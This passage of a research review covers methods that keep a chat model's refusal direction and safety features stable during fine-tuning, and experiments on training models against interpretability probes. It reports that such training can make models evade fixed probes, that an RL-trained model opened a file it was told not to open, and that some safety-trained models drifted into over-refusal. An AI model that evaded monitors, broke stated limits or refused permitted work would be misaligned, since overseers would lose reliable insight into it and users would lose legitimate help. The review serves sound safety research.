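They then controlled the two subspaces separately in a linear network with 11 hidden units, which learned to recognise the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. Before each update, they multiplied the part of the gradient in the range by $\alpha$ and the part in the null space by $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, which protects the read-out, the network kept the first task about as well as if its hidden layer had been frozen, and it learned the second as well as an unrestricted network. Lowering $\beta$ made the network learn the second task less well without improving its performance on the first.

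Protecting a representation is harder in a deep network, because the last layer's read-out doesn't directly show which changes in earlier layers will affect it. Anthes and colleagues estimated the relevant directions at every layer from the gradients of the old task's loss, using a variant of orthogonal gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, split into two tasks of five classes, this preserved the first task almost completely and slightly reduced learning on the second. It did better than elastic weight consolidation on both tasks. The researchers recalculated the directions every 200 steps to keep them current, each time from 20 passes over the old data. Because the method needs that data, they present it mainly as a tool for analysis. It also needs a lot of computing resources, so they kept the network's layers small.

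Si and Qin did not try a narrow anchor, so we can't tell from their result how much protecting a single direction would hinder later learning. A narrow anchor leaves other read-outs of the same layer unprotected.

### Reserving a direction from the start

All these anchors hold a representation where earlier training put it. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) instead chooses a direction before training and trains the network to represent the concept along it. The experiment used a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The inputs were colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The compressed version $z$ had four or five coordinates and was always rescaled to length 1.

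The researchers reserved the first coordinate for red. For a few examples labelled "red", they added the penalty

$$1 - z \cdot v, \qquad v = (1, 0, 0, 0),$$

which is zero when $z$ points exactly along $v$. A further term kept different colours from crowding together. The network saw 96,064 training examples, of which only about 83 carried the label, and the labelling was deliberately noisy. Similar colours nevertheless arranged themselves around the chosen direction.

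Fraser and Wielopolski tested the arrangement by removing the first coordinate of $z$ while the network ran. The mean squared error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 they expected if the network produced medium grey instead. Reconstructions of lime, purple and grey were unaffected. But when they permanently deleted the weights that write and read this coordinate, the network lost cyan as well as red. The penalty had pulled red toward one end of the axis but had not stopped other colours from using the rest of it.

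To reserve the axis for red alone, they trained a five-coordinate version with extra penalties that pushed every colour away from the axis. The penalties were strong at first and then weakened, so that the labelled examples could pull red onto it. Deleting the weights now removed red and left cyan intact. The published examples come from the best of 60 training runs for each design, and the permanent deletion was less consistent across runs than the temporary one.

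For a network that keeps learning, a chosen direction may have an advantage over recorded activations. A developer could label new examples of the concept as they appear and train their activations toward the same $v$, so the concept could expand while its read-out stays the same. An anchor to old activations cannot do this, because it also preserves the old network's mistakes.

Reserving one of five coordinates for red worked in an autoencoder that learned a single task with the anchor in place, but nobody has shown that red would stay there if the network went on to learn a second task. The main experiments did not test this, because the researchers modified the trained network instead of teaching it anything new. They also left open how to apply the method to transformers, including which layers to constrain and how to label abstract concepts in text.

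## Holding the refusal direction of chat models during fine-tuning

The closest tests of protecting one chosen direction in a language model involve refusal. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and much of this behaviour depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Researchers can preserve that direction during fine-tuning and then check whether the model still refuses.

### Finding the direction

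Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each chat model and recorded the activations. If $\mu_\ell$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ for the harmful instructions and $\nu_\ell$ is the average for the harmless ones, the candidate direction is the *difference of means*,

$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell - \nu_\ell .$$

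They computed this vector at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, then kept the one that affected refusal most on separate validation prompts.

In 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the component along the refusal direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal, whereas a direction found by an ordinary probe may only correlate with a behaviour.

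However, one direction may not capture all of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of underspecified requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy were more alike. Steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but removing directions showed that refusal had several components. Anchoring one direction during fine-tuning therefore probably protects the shared core of refusal but lets some of the other components change.

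### How far it drifts

Du and colleagues used the same difference of means to track the refusal direction during ordinary fine-tuning. They trained LoRA adapters on LLaMA2 (7 billion parameters), LLaMA3 (8 billion) and Qwen2 (7 billion) for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original.

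The refusal direction moved throughout training, but most during the first pass. Du and colleagues attribute the large early movement to the high loss at the start, which produces large updates. The drift grew with depth in the two LLaMA models. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep layers.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning turns a related "harmfulness direction" in models that write code. Training on harmful examples turned it by 54.4° on average, compared with 20.4° when a defence called SafeHold was used, although SafeHold doesn't explicitly optimise angles. Across five models, the probability of opening an answer with a refusal was 0.52–0.92 before training. After training, it was 0.03–0.07 without SafeHold and 0.34–0.77 with it. In these experiments, the training that better preserved refusal also better preserved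 the direction.

The angle between the original and recomputed directions is an imperfect guide to whether the original still works as a read-out. Suppose the average activation is $(1, 0)$ for harmful requests and $(0, 0)$ for harmless ones, so $r = (1, 0)$. If training moves the harmful average to $(1, 1)$, the recomputed direction is $(1, 1)$, 45° from the original, but the projection onto the original $r$ is still 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. If training instead moves the harmful average to $(0.5, 0)$, the angle is zero, but the projection for harmful requests falls to 0.5.

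### A penalty on one coordinate per layer

ProCon, the method that Du and colleagues propose, holds the projection onto the original direction. Let $z_{\ell,j} = r_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,j}$ be the projection at layer $\ell$ for the $j$-th token of a training answer, with $r_\ell$ scaled to length 1, and let $z^0_{\ell,j}$ be its value in the original model. For each training example, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell} \sum_{j} \big| z_{\ell,j} - z^0_{\ell,j} \big| .$$

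This is the narrow kind of anchor that Si and Qin did not try in their image network.

Because ProCon penalizes the absolute value of a projection's change, a strong enough penalty can hold the projection exactly in place, though only on the training text. The squared penalties in earlier sections cannot do this. Suppose the new task pulls a projection from 5 toward 3, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(z - 3)^2$. Under ProCon's penalty, the projection settles at 4 when $\alpha = 1$ and stays at exactly 5 when $\alpha$ is 2 or more. Under a squared penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(z-5)^2$, it settles at 4.33 when $\alpha = 2$ and does not stay at 5 for any finite $\alpha$.

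With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training, the penalty reduced the damage to refusal, and the models learned the task as well as they did without it. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, they refused harmful requests more often but learned the task less well.

It is surprising that holding one coordinate per layer hurts task performance at all, and Du and colleagues did not isolate the reason. The penalty may outweigh the task loss. In a 32-layer model, an average deviation of 0.1 per layer adds 3.2 to the loss for each token at $\alpha = 1$, while the task loss per token in fine-tuning is often around 1. Alternatively, the direction may carry information needed for the task, because a difference of means picks up anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts.

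Du and colleagues made two changes to avoid this drawback. Since the direction drifts most at the start of fine-tuning, they applied the strong penalty only during a warm-up and then trained normally without it. The warm-up lasted about four passes over the data for the LLaMA models and sixteen for Qwen2. They also added 1,000 safety examples to the training data. Ordinary training text lies mostly on the harmless side of the direction, so a penalty measured on that text alone does little to preserve the model's response to harmful requests. The safety examples supply such requests, and adding them roughly halved the warm-up each model needed.

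In the table, attack success is the average over six sets of harmful requests, some of them disguised, and counts any answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a success. Accuracy is the share of 500 new reasoning problems that the model solved.

| Training | LLaMA2: attacks | LLaMA2: accuracy | LLaMA3: attacks | LLaMA3: accuracy | Qwen2: attacks | Qwen2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
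| None | 6.1% | 41.6% | 5.7% | 73.6% | 18.9% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 76.6% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 76.4% | 36.3% | 74.8% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% | 66.4% | 37.9% | 77.0% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Strong penalty early, safety data | 12.9% | 67.0% | 9.2% | 76.2% | 17.6% | 76.0% |

By itself, the early penalty prevented about three quarters of the rise in attack success on LLaMA2, half on LLaMA3 and 70% on Qwen2, with no loss of accuracy. Freezing the safety layers prevented only a quarter of the rise on LLaMA2 and also reduced learning.

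It is less clear how much the penalty adds once the safety data are present. On LLaMA2, safety data without the penalty left attack success at 35.3%, so the penalty clearly helped. Du and colleagues do not report this control for the other two models. A rival method called SWAT shifts more of the early learning onto parts of the network that affect safety less. On LLaMA3, its attack success rate was 11.0% with the same safety data. SWAT does not anchor the refusal direction, so most of the improvement from 37.9% to 9.2% may come from the data.

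The method also worked on LLaMA2 when the training data included 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Attack success was 67.1% after ordinary training, 39.8% with the early penalty, and 15.2% with both the early penalty and safety data, while task accuracy was almost the same. In a separate run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, attack success was 51.4% after ordinary training and 9.5% with the full method, and accuracy was only 0.2 points lower with the full method.

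Penalising only the last layer worked less well than penalising every layer. On LLaMA2, attack success was 48.3% when the light penalty covered only the last layer and 28.8% when it covered all of them. ProCon also kept the recomputed directions closer to the originals, especially with safety data. This is consistent with the idea that drift causes the loss of refusal but doesn't prove it, because safety examples can also teach refusal directly.

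ProCon constrains the refusal direction only during the warm-up. Du and colleagues tried keeping a very light penalty for the rest of training, but it changed attack success by at most about three points and did not always lower it. The direction probably stays near its old position because the loss is low by then and the updates are small. If the developer later added unfamiliar data, the loss and the updates would grow again, and the direction could drift as it did in the first pass. Repeating the warm-up might help, but nobody has tested that.

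*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried recomputing the refusal direction while the model trained, for a different defence. The recomputed direction was so unstable that it often failed to control refusal, and the paper went back to a direction computed once in advance.

### When refusal survives and the direction doesn't

The experiments with frozen lower layers showed that a model can keep its representation of harmful requests yet stop refusing them. The reverse can happen too. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, in various orders. They merged each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. During every task they mixed in the same 500 prompts, 350 harmful and 150 harmless.

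They compared two ways of using these prompts. The first trained the model on supplied answers, with refusals for the harmful requests and compliant answers for the harmless ones. The second, distillation, penalised differences between the model's output scores and the original model's.

On Mistral, training on supplied answers lowered attack success by an average of 51.1 percentage points relative to the original model, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that looked suspicious by 53.4 points. Distillation changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. The distilled model kept a refusal direction closer to the original, yet complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on supplied answers. On Llama, the model trained on supplied answers largely kept refusing even when the researchers removed its current refusal direction from its activations.

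Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that a preserved direction is not a reliable sign of safety. The Mistral results also support a slightly different reading, in which the stable direction went with unchanged behaviour. Distillation changed both kinds of behaviour least, and the original model was not very safe. The Llama result is harder to reconcile with the view that refusal depends on a single direction, because it suggests that new safety training had made refusal depend on something else.

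ProCon's best results also rely on safety examples. Du and colleagues report attack success and task accuracy but not how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the gain from the safety data could come from over-refusal.

### Protecting several directions at once

If refusal uses several directions, a developer can protect the subspace that they span. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze the whole chat model and train small edits to its activations, as in the representation fine-tuning described earlier. Where an edit changes the activation $h$ by $\Delta(h)$, they add a penalty proportional to

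$$\lVert B B^\top \Delta(h) \rVert^2 ,$$

where the columns of $B$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the refusal directions at that layer. Edits perpendicular to these directions are free.

The penalty compares the activations just before and just after an edit. If lower layers also have edits, the activation before this edit may already differ from the original model's, and the penalty does not include that difference. Comparing the edited activation with the original model's activation at the same layer would include it.

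In their main test, Asif and Amiri trained LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on only ten harmful examples. On three sets of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 67.5% to 75% of the time after ordinary LoRA training, but at most 3% of the time with RefusalGuard. However, the LLaMA model trained with RefusalGuard solved 67.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 76.0% for the LoRA model, and scored about six points lower on science questions and on following instructions.

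These gaps are hard to interpret as evidence that the penalty impairs new learning, because the ten harmful examples don't teach mathematics. The comparison also doesn't include the same edits without the penalty, so part of the gap may come from editing activations instead of training LoRA adapters.

### CWAC: weights and features together

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines gradient projection with an anchor penalty in a method called CWAC (coupled weight and activation constraints).

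CWAC applies its weight constraint to the last matrix of the feed-forward block in the middle layers. It collects this matrix's inputs $X$ while the original model refuses harmful prompts, finds the directions along which those inputs have almost no component, and restricts weight updates to those directions, so that $\Delta W X \approx 0$. This is the same condition as in gradient projection memory, with harmful prompts as the reference inputs.

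The activation constraint uses a sparse autoencoder trained on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refused. CWAC selects the 100 features most relevant to safety from the autoencoder's dictionary. At every training step, it runs a batch of harmful prompts through the model and penalises the squared difference between these features' current and recorded values. This penalty covers the protected concept even when the new task's inputs don't involve it, unlike the concept anchor of Kowsar and colleagues, which uses only those inputs.

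The researchers tested CWAC by fine-tuning all the weights of four chat models separately on sentiment, news topics and GSM8K, with 5,000 examples and three passes each. Averaged over the tasks, CWAC reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts from 52.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.8% on Llama 2, from 66.0% to 9.8% on Llama 3, from 64.5% to 24.2% on Mistral and from 42.2% to 10.1% on Gemma 2. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning or slightly exceeded it. On each model, the safest of five rival defences still allowed more unsafe answers than CWAC and was 7 to 14 percentage points less accurate. CWAC added less than 10% to training time, not counting the 6.5 hours needed to train its autoencoder.

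One reason for caution about the figures is that Llama 2 reached 70.8% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning in these experiments, more than twice the 32.2% that Du and colleagues obtained with a chat model of the same family and size. The protection also weakened at a higher learning rate. At 0.0001, five times the usual setting, the unsafe share was 68% under CWAC, compared with 80% under ordinary training.

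The next table, from a different set of runs, separates the effects of the two constraints. It gives the average share of unsafe answers over the three tasks, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the averages printed in the paper don't match them.

| Model | Ordinary | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
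| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Either constraint prevented most of the damage, and the weight constraint worked better on every model. Using both helped further on three models, but on Mistral the weight constraint worked better alone. Oddly, using both also gave higher task accuracy than using one or neither on all four models. The extra restrictions may have reduced overfitting, but the paper doesn't test this explanation and gives no error bars.

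### Does protection need both constraints?

Peng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that neither constraint can be enough alone. They consider a single layer $y = f(Wh)$, where $f$ acts on each coordinate separately. For small changes, the output moves by about

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot \big( W_0\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0 \big),$$

where $W_0$ and $h_0$ are the original weights and input and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If training keeps $W$ fixed, the output can still move because $h$ changes. If it keeps $h$ fixed, the output can still move because $W$ changes.

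The formula is right for one layer, but it doesn't show that weight constraints are insufficient for a network. On a fixed prompt, $h$ can change only if some upstream weight changes. As earlier sections showed, freezing every upstream weight keeps $h$ fixed for all inputs, and exact projection in every upstream layer keeps it fixed for the reference inputs.

CWAC needs its second constraint, an anchor on the resulting activations, because its weight constraint is incomplete. The weight constraint leaves the attention weights and the other feed-forward matrices free, so the inputs to the protected matrices can change. In addition, the published algorithm projects the gradient, but the experiments use the AdamW optimiser, which can undo part of the projection. The anchor can correct for both problems.

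The other half of the argument is more convincing. An anchor measured on some prompts guarantees nothing about prompts with different activations. But CWAC's projection has the same limitation, since it comes from a sample of harmful prompts and allows changes of any size in directions that the sample doesn't use. Combining the constraints therefore still leaves the protection dependent on the reference prompts. If these contain only blunt requests for harm, the model's response to subtler ones remains largely unprotected. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly explicit requests.

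### Is there a safety subspace to protect?

Both halves of CWAC assume that safety occupies a part of the network that training can avoid. In the experiments described earlier, Ponkshe and colleagues found no such separation among the leading directions of weight change. Two further experiments tested for one elsewhere.

In one experiment, they compared the weight changes produced by alignment, training on mathematics and training on harmful data. The strongest overlap was between the changes from harmful training and those from mathematical training. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should mostly undo alignment, so its changes should overlap most with those from alignment. In the other experiment, they passed 5,000 prompts from each of several datasets through the models and found the directions that accounted for most of the activations' squared size. Mathematical and harmful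 prompts sometimes shared more of these directions than two sets of harmful prompts did.

The activation result doesn't rule out a usable refusal direction, because a direction can separate two groups while accounting for little of their average squared size. Suppose the first coordinate has mean 0 and variance 100 in both groups. The second has variance 1 in both groups, and its mean is 2 for harmful prompts and −2 for mathematical ones. The first coordinate then makes up 95% of the average squared size in each group, so the groups have the same leading direction. But their means on the second coordinate are four standard deviations apart, so a probe can separate them almost without error.

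The weight results are a more serious problem for defences that derive their protected subspace from weight differences. SafeLoRA, the best known of these, subtracts a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and treats the difference as a safety subspace. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects each layer's update onto this subspace if the projected update would differ too much from the original. It needs no training data or extra training, but if the subspace mostly reflects general learning, the projection will also remove useful changes.

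### Measuring safety and ability together

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLoRA on four models, choosing the fine-tuning settings by their effect on the new task. They put 1,840 unsafe questions to each fine-tuned model and used Llama Guard, a classifier, to judge the answers. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy followed by the share of harmful answers. The SafeLoRA columns show its most accurate and safest versions.

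| Model and task | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama 1B, advanced science | 26.1%, 9.4% | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% | 46.3%, 6.0% |
| Qwen 8B, GSM8K | 44.4%, 6.8% | 76.8%, 7.0% | 81.6%, 5.9% | 71.0%, 5.1% |
| Qwen 8B, advanced science | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |
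| Qwen 4B, school science | 78.2%, 27.0% | 86.9%, 48.7% | 85.9%, 5.8% | 84.8%, 4.5% |

The safest version of Llama 8B gave nearly two thirds fewer harmful answers but learned almost none of the new mathematics. The most accurate version kept nearly all of the learning and still halved the share of harmful answers. On advanced science, SafeLoRA made Qwen 8B both less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA.

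The 48.7% for Qwen 4B is misleading for another reason. The school science task requires single-letter answers, and the fine-tuned models began answering the safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety.

Even when answers are coherent, the measured change in safety depends on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. For a small model, a compliance classifier and a harm classifier sometimes gave opposite results about whether safety was improving. Overall, models often became less safe in the first two passes over the data and then recovered. Du and colleagues found large losses of refusal after ten passes, but they included disguised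 requests and used different models and data, so the studies don't directly contradict each other.

By this standard, ProCon's evidence is fairly good. Du and colleagues measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task and trained their models on full sentences. Attack success counts an incoherent answer as a successful attack, but a second measure, GPT-4o's rating of the harm in each answer, also improved greatly. CWAC's sentiment and news tasks have one-word or very short answers, so its baselines are more likely to have the problem that Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe. Its results on GSM8K, which has longer answers, are similarly strong.

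### How much the protected models learned

The capability gains in all these experiments were small. With ProCon and safety data, accuracy on the reasoning task rose by 25 percentage points on LLaMA2, 13 on Qwen2 and 3 on LLaMA3. These are gains on new problems from the same collection as the training data, not a broad increase in ability. Some of the larger gains with SafeLoRA may come from learning the answer format, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that format differences could lower measured accuracy. The published CWAC results omit the original models' accuracy, so they don't show how much the models gained.

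The size of the gain also didn't predict the damage to refusal. In Du and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA3 gained the least but had the highest attack success, both after ordinary training and with the early penalty alone. A small gain on a test therefore doesn't show that training left the refusal direction unchanged, and how far training moves the network may matter more. Du and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on fewer than 20,000 examples, and CWAC's protection had already weakened badly at a higher learning rate. None of these methods has been tried through a long reinforcement-learning run or a second round of pretraining, where a model's abilities could grow much more.

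## A fixed probe used as a training target

In most of the experiments so far, training neither rewarded nor penalized the model for changing the representation that the probe reads, and drift was a side effect. For example, in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model learned to code by reinforcement learning. Even when the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, its score fell to 0.792.

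The training loss can include the probe's score, as it would if a developer defined an agent's goal by the probe's read-out. Training can then lower the loss either by changing what the model does or by changing the activations so that the probe misreads them. Libon and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

### The loss and the models

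The researchers wanted to make models safer without showing them any good answers. They started with two chat models that comply with harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction they had removed, and Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation. They fitted a linear probe $z(h) = w \cdot h + b$ to the residual stream at layer 19, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a labelled dataset. A positive score means "harmful".

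They then trained LoRA adapters for 50 updates. At each update the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the loss was

$$L = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta\big).$$

The first term averages over the tokens $T$ of the model's own answers and pushes every score down to $-1$ or lower. The second term penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities and the original model's, measured on a separate pool of ordinary instructions. Like self-distillation, this term helps keep the model useful but doesn't constrain the activations for harmful answers.

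The researchers kept the probe fixed in one set of runs and refitted it after every update in another, using the current model's activations on the same labelled answers. They also tried a stricter detector that flags a token if any of its 16 nonlinear probes does.

### Behaviour with fixed and refitted probes

The table shows how harmful a judge model rated the answers to 40 new requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each run, Libon and colleagues considered only the checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the model's average score on three general benchmarks, and picked the one whose answers to a different set of prompts were least harmful.

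| Probe in the training loss | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, refitted | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Sixteen nonlinear probes, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sixteen nonlinear probes, refitted | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Refitting the probe helped, while making it more complex didn't. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update worked about as well as continuing from the old one.

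At the selected checkpoints, the safer models explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses. They often reinterpreted the request instead. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" of a chicken dish. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were incoherent. The probe loss specifies only what an answer should not be, so incoherent text also satisfies it.

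To improve honesty, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with probes for dishonesty at layers 20 to 35. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a refitted linear probe, 70% with the 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. For instance, when told to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained one disputed the premise. But they report no honesty result for fixed probes, so the evidence that refitting improves results comes only from the harmfulness experiments.

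### Where the activations went

With a fixed probe, the activations for harmful and harmless answers both moved in the direction that lowers the score. Suppose the score is the first coordinate of $h$, and the average activation is $(2, 0)$ for harmful answers and $(-2, 0)$ for harmless ones. If training shifts everything by $(-3, 0)$, the scores become $-1$ and $-5$. The loss is zero for both, and the probe flags nothing. But the two groups are as far apart as before, and a threshold of $-3$ would separate them.

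This also suggests why refitting changed the outcome. A probe refitted after the shift computes $h_1 + 3$, so harmful answers score 2 again. Training can keep shifting the activations, but refitting the probe each time means that only answers that resemble the harmless ones will keep a low score. In the experiments, the refitted probes turned by up to about 90° from their starting direction.

Both concepts remained linearly readable after training. A new linear probe fitted to the finished model distinguished harmful from harmless answers with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, whether training had used refitted or fixed probes. The AUC for the starting models was 0.88 and 0.89. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. A fixed probe can therefore fail completely even though the concept it was meant to detect is still linearly readable.

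Libon and colleagues conclude that developers can train against probes without losing the ability to monitor a model. That is true if the monitor can be a new probe, but the result is much worse for a read-out that has to stay the same. In a follow-up, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the harmfulness experiment and kept testing the original probe. Its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe in the loss was fixed or refitted. A new probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86.

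A shift common to all activations can't explain this drop in AUC, because it wouldn't change how the original probe ranks answers. The activations must also have moved relative to one another along the old direction, so recalibrating the probe's threshold would not have fixed the probe. After 400 updates on Mistral with a refitted probe, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers *below* harmless ones more often than not.

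### Two routes from a score to the weights

Fel and colleagues trace the damage to one part of the gradient. Let $y$ be an answer that the model writes with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, let $z_\theta(y)$ be its probe score, and let $\rho$ turn the score into a cost. The gradient of the expected cost has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\rho(z_\theta(y))] = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(z_\theta(y))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(z_\theta(y))\, \nabla_\theta z_\theta(y)\big].$$

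The first term makes penalized answers less likely. The second, which Libon and colleagues' loss relies on, changes an answer's score without changing the answer. A developer can drop the second term by treating the score as a constant, as reinforcement learning does with a reward.

When Fel and colleagues used the same probe as a reward, its AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. To check that the second term, the loss on the model's own activations, was responsible, they added it to a run that scored the model's text with a frozen copy of the original network. With the term added, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.67 instead of 0.82, and on Llama it was 0.74 instead of 0.84.

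They found the same pattern in a task where the model also improved at the task itself. Qwen3.5-9B was trained with reinforcement learning to reach a target number using arithmetic, and the target was in a file it had been told not to open. Under ordinary training, it was opening the file in every attempt within ten updates. Penalising a probe's score for forbidden file access nearly eliminated this, and the model learned to solve 96% to 98% of the problems without opening the file. After 150 updates, the original probe's accuracy had fallen from 98% to 57% if gradients passed through the score, but only to 87–90% if they did not. So a fixed probe can remain partly accurate while its score is penalised and the model gains ability, though the gain here was on one narrow game.

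*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) had argued for such a separation on theoretical grounds. Byrnes agrees with critics that training a language model directly against an interpretability tool will teach it to defeat the tool. But if the tool's score affects only what the system wants, and a separate learning process shapes what it believes, no gradient directly corrupts the beliefs that the tool reads. The protection is incomplete, because if the system finds by chance a plan that achieves the unwanted result without raising the score, the reward will still reinforce that plan.

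Earlier evidence is mixed, which fits this caveat. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that this kind of training could produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites a study in which models learned during reinforcement learning to evade ordinary linear probes, but not probes that combine evidence across tokens more robustly. Preventing gradients from flowing through the probe's score removes the most direct way this training can fail, but it can still fail in other ways.

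### What an anchor would have to resist

An anchor penalty that works against incidental drift may be far too weak here, because the training loss pushes on the protected quantity at every step. Suppose a harmful answer has a score of 2 and the probe loss pulls that score down with a constant slope of 1. Adding a squared anchor $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(z - 2)^2$ stops the score at $2 - 1/\lambda$, which is 1 for $\lambda = 1$ and 1.9 for $\lambda = 10$. An absolute penalty like ProCon's can hold the score at exactly 2, but only if it is stronger than the pull from the probe loss.

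But an anchor that succeeds also cancels the change that was supposed to improve the model. Libon and colleagues' method changes behaviour by moving activations at layer 19, so holding those activations in place for the same text would remove most of its effect. Neither they nor Fel and colleagues tried adding such an anchor. It makes more sense to send the training signal along a route that doesn't pass through the representation.

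Scoring the text with a frozen copy of the original network does this most thoroughly, since training cannot change the copy. On both models, a reward from a frozen copy cut harmfulness on one test set from about 0.7 to 0.01, while the refitted probe loss cut it to 0.16 and 0.19. After training with the frozen copy, the original probe still worked, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85. However, these models refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained with the probe loss.

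In longer runs, maximising the probe's score made the models' answers worse, even though the read-out was protected. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still had an AUC of about 0.85, but the answers to harmful prompts had become long moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts, and Llama only 58%.

Another option is to penalise the model's *use* of a concept instead of its presence. Let $c$ be the concept's coordinate in the activation and $a$ the sensitivity of the model's output to it. The penalty $a^2$ shrinks only if the output stops depending on the concept. The penalty $(ac)^2$ also shrinks if the concept disappears from the activation. Fel and colleagues tested both penalties on an image model that had to recognise birds, although the background, land or water, perfectly predicted the label in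 training. Both penalties made the model rely on the bird. When they were applied at the last layer, the original background detector stayed nearly perfect under $a^2$ but fell toward chance under $(ac)^2$.

The second penalty did less damage in a language model. Fel and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during preference training, in which most of the preferred answers came from a strong model and most of the rejected ones from a weak model. This training normally makes the OLMo model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who are wrong. With the penalty, the model kept its benchmark gains without becoming more sycophantic, and the original sycophancy detector's AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931.

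### How far refitting can be trusted

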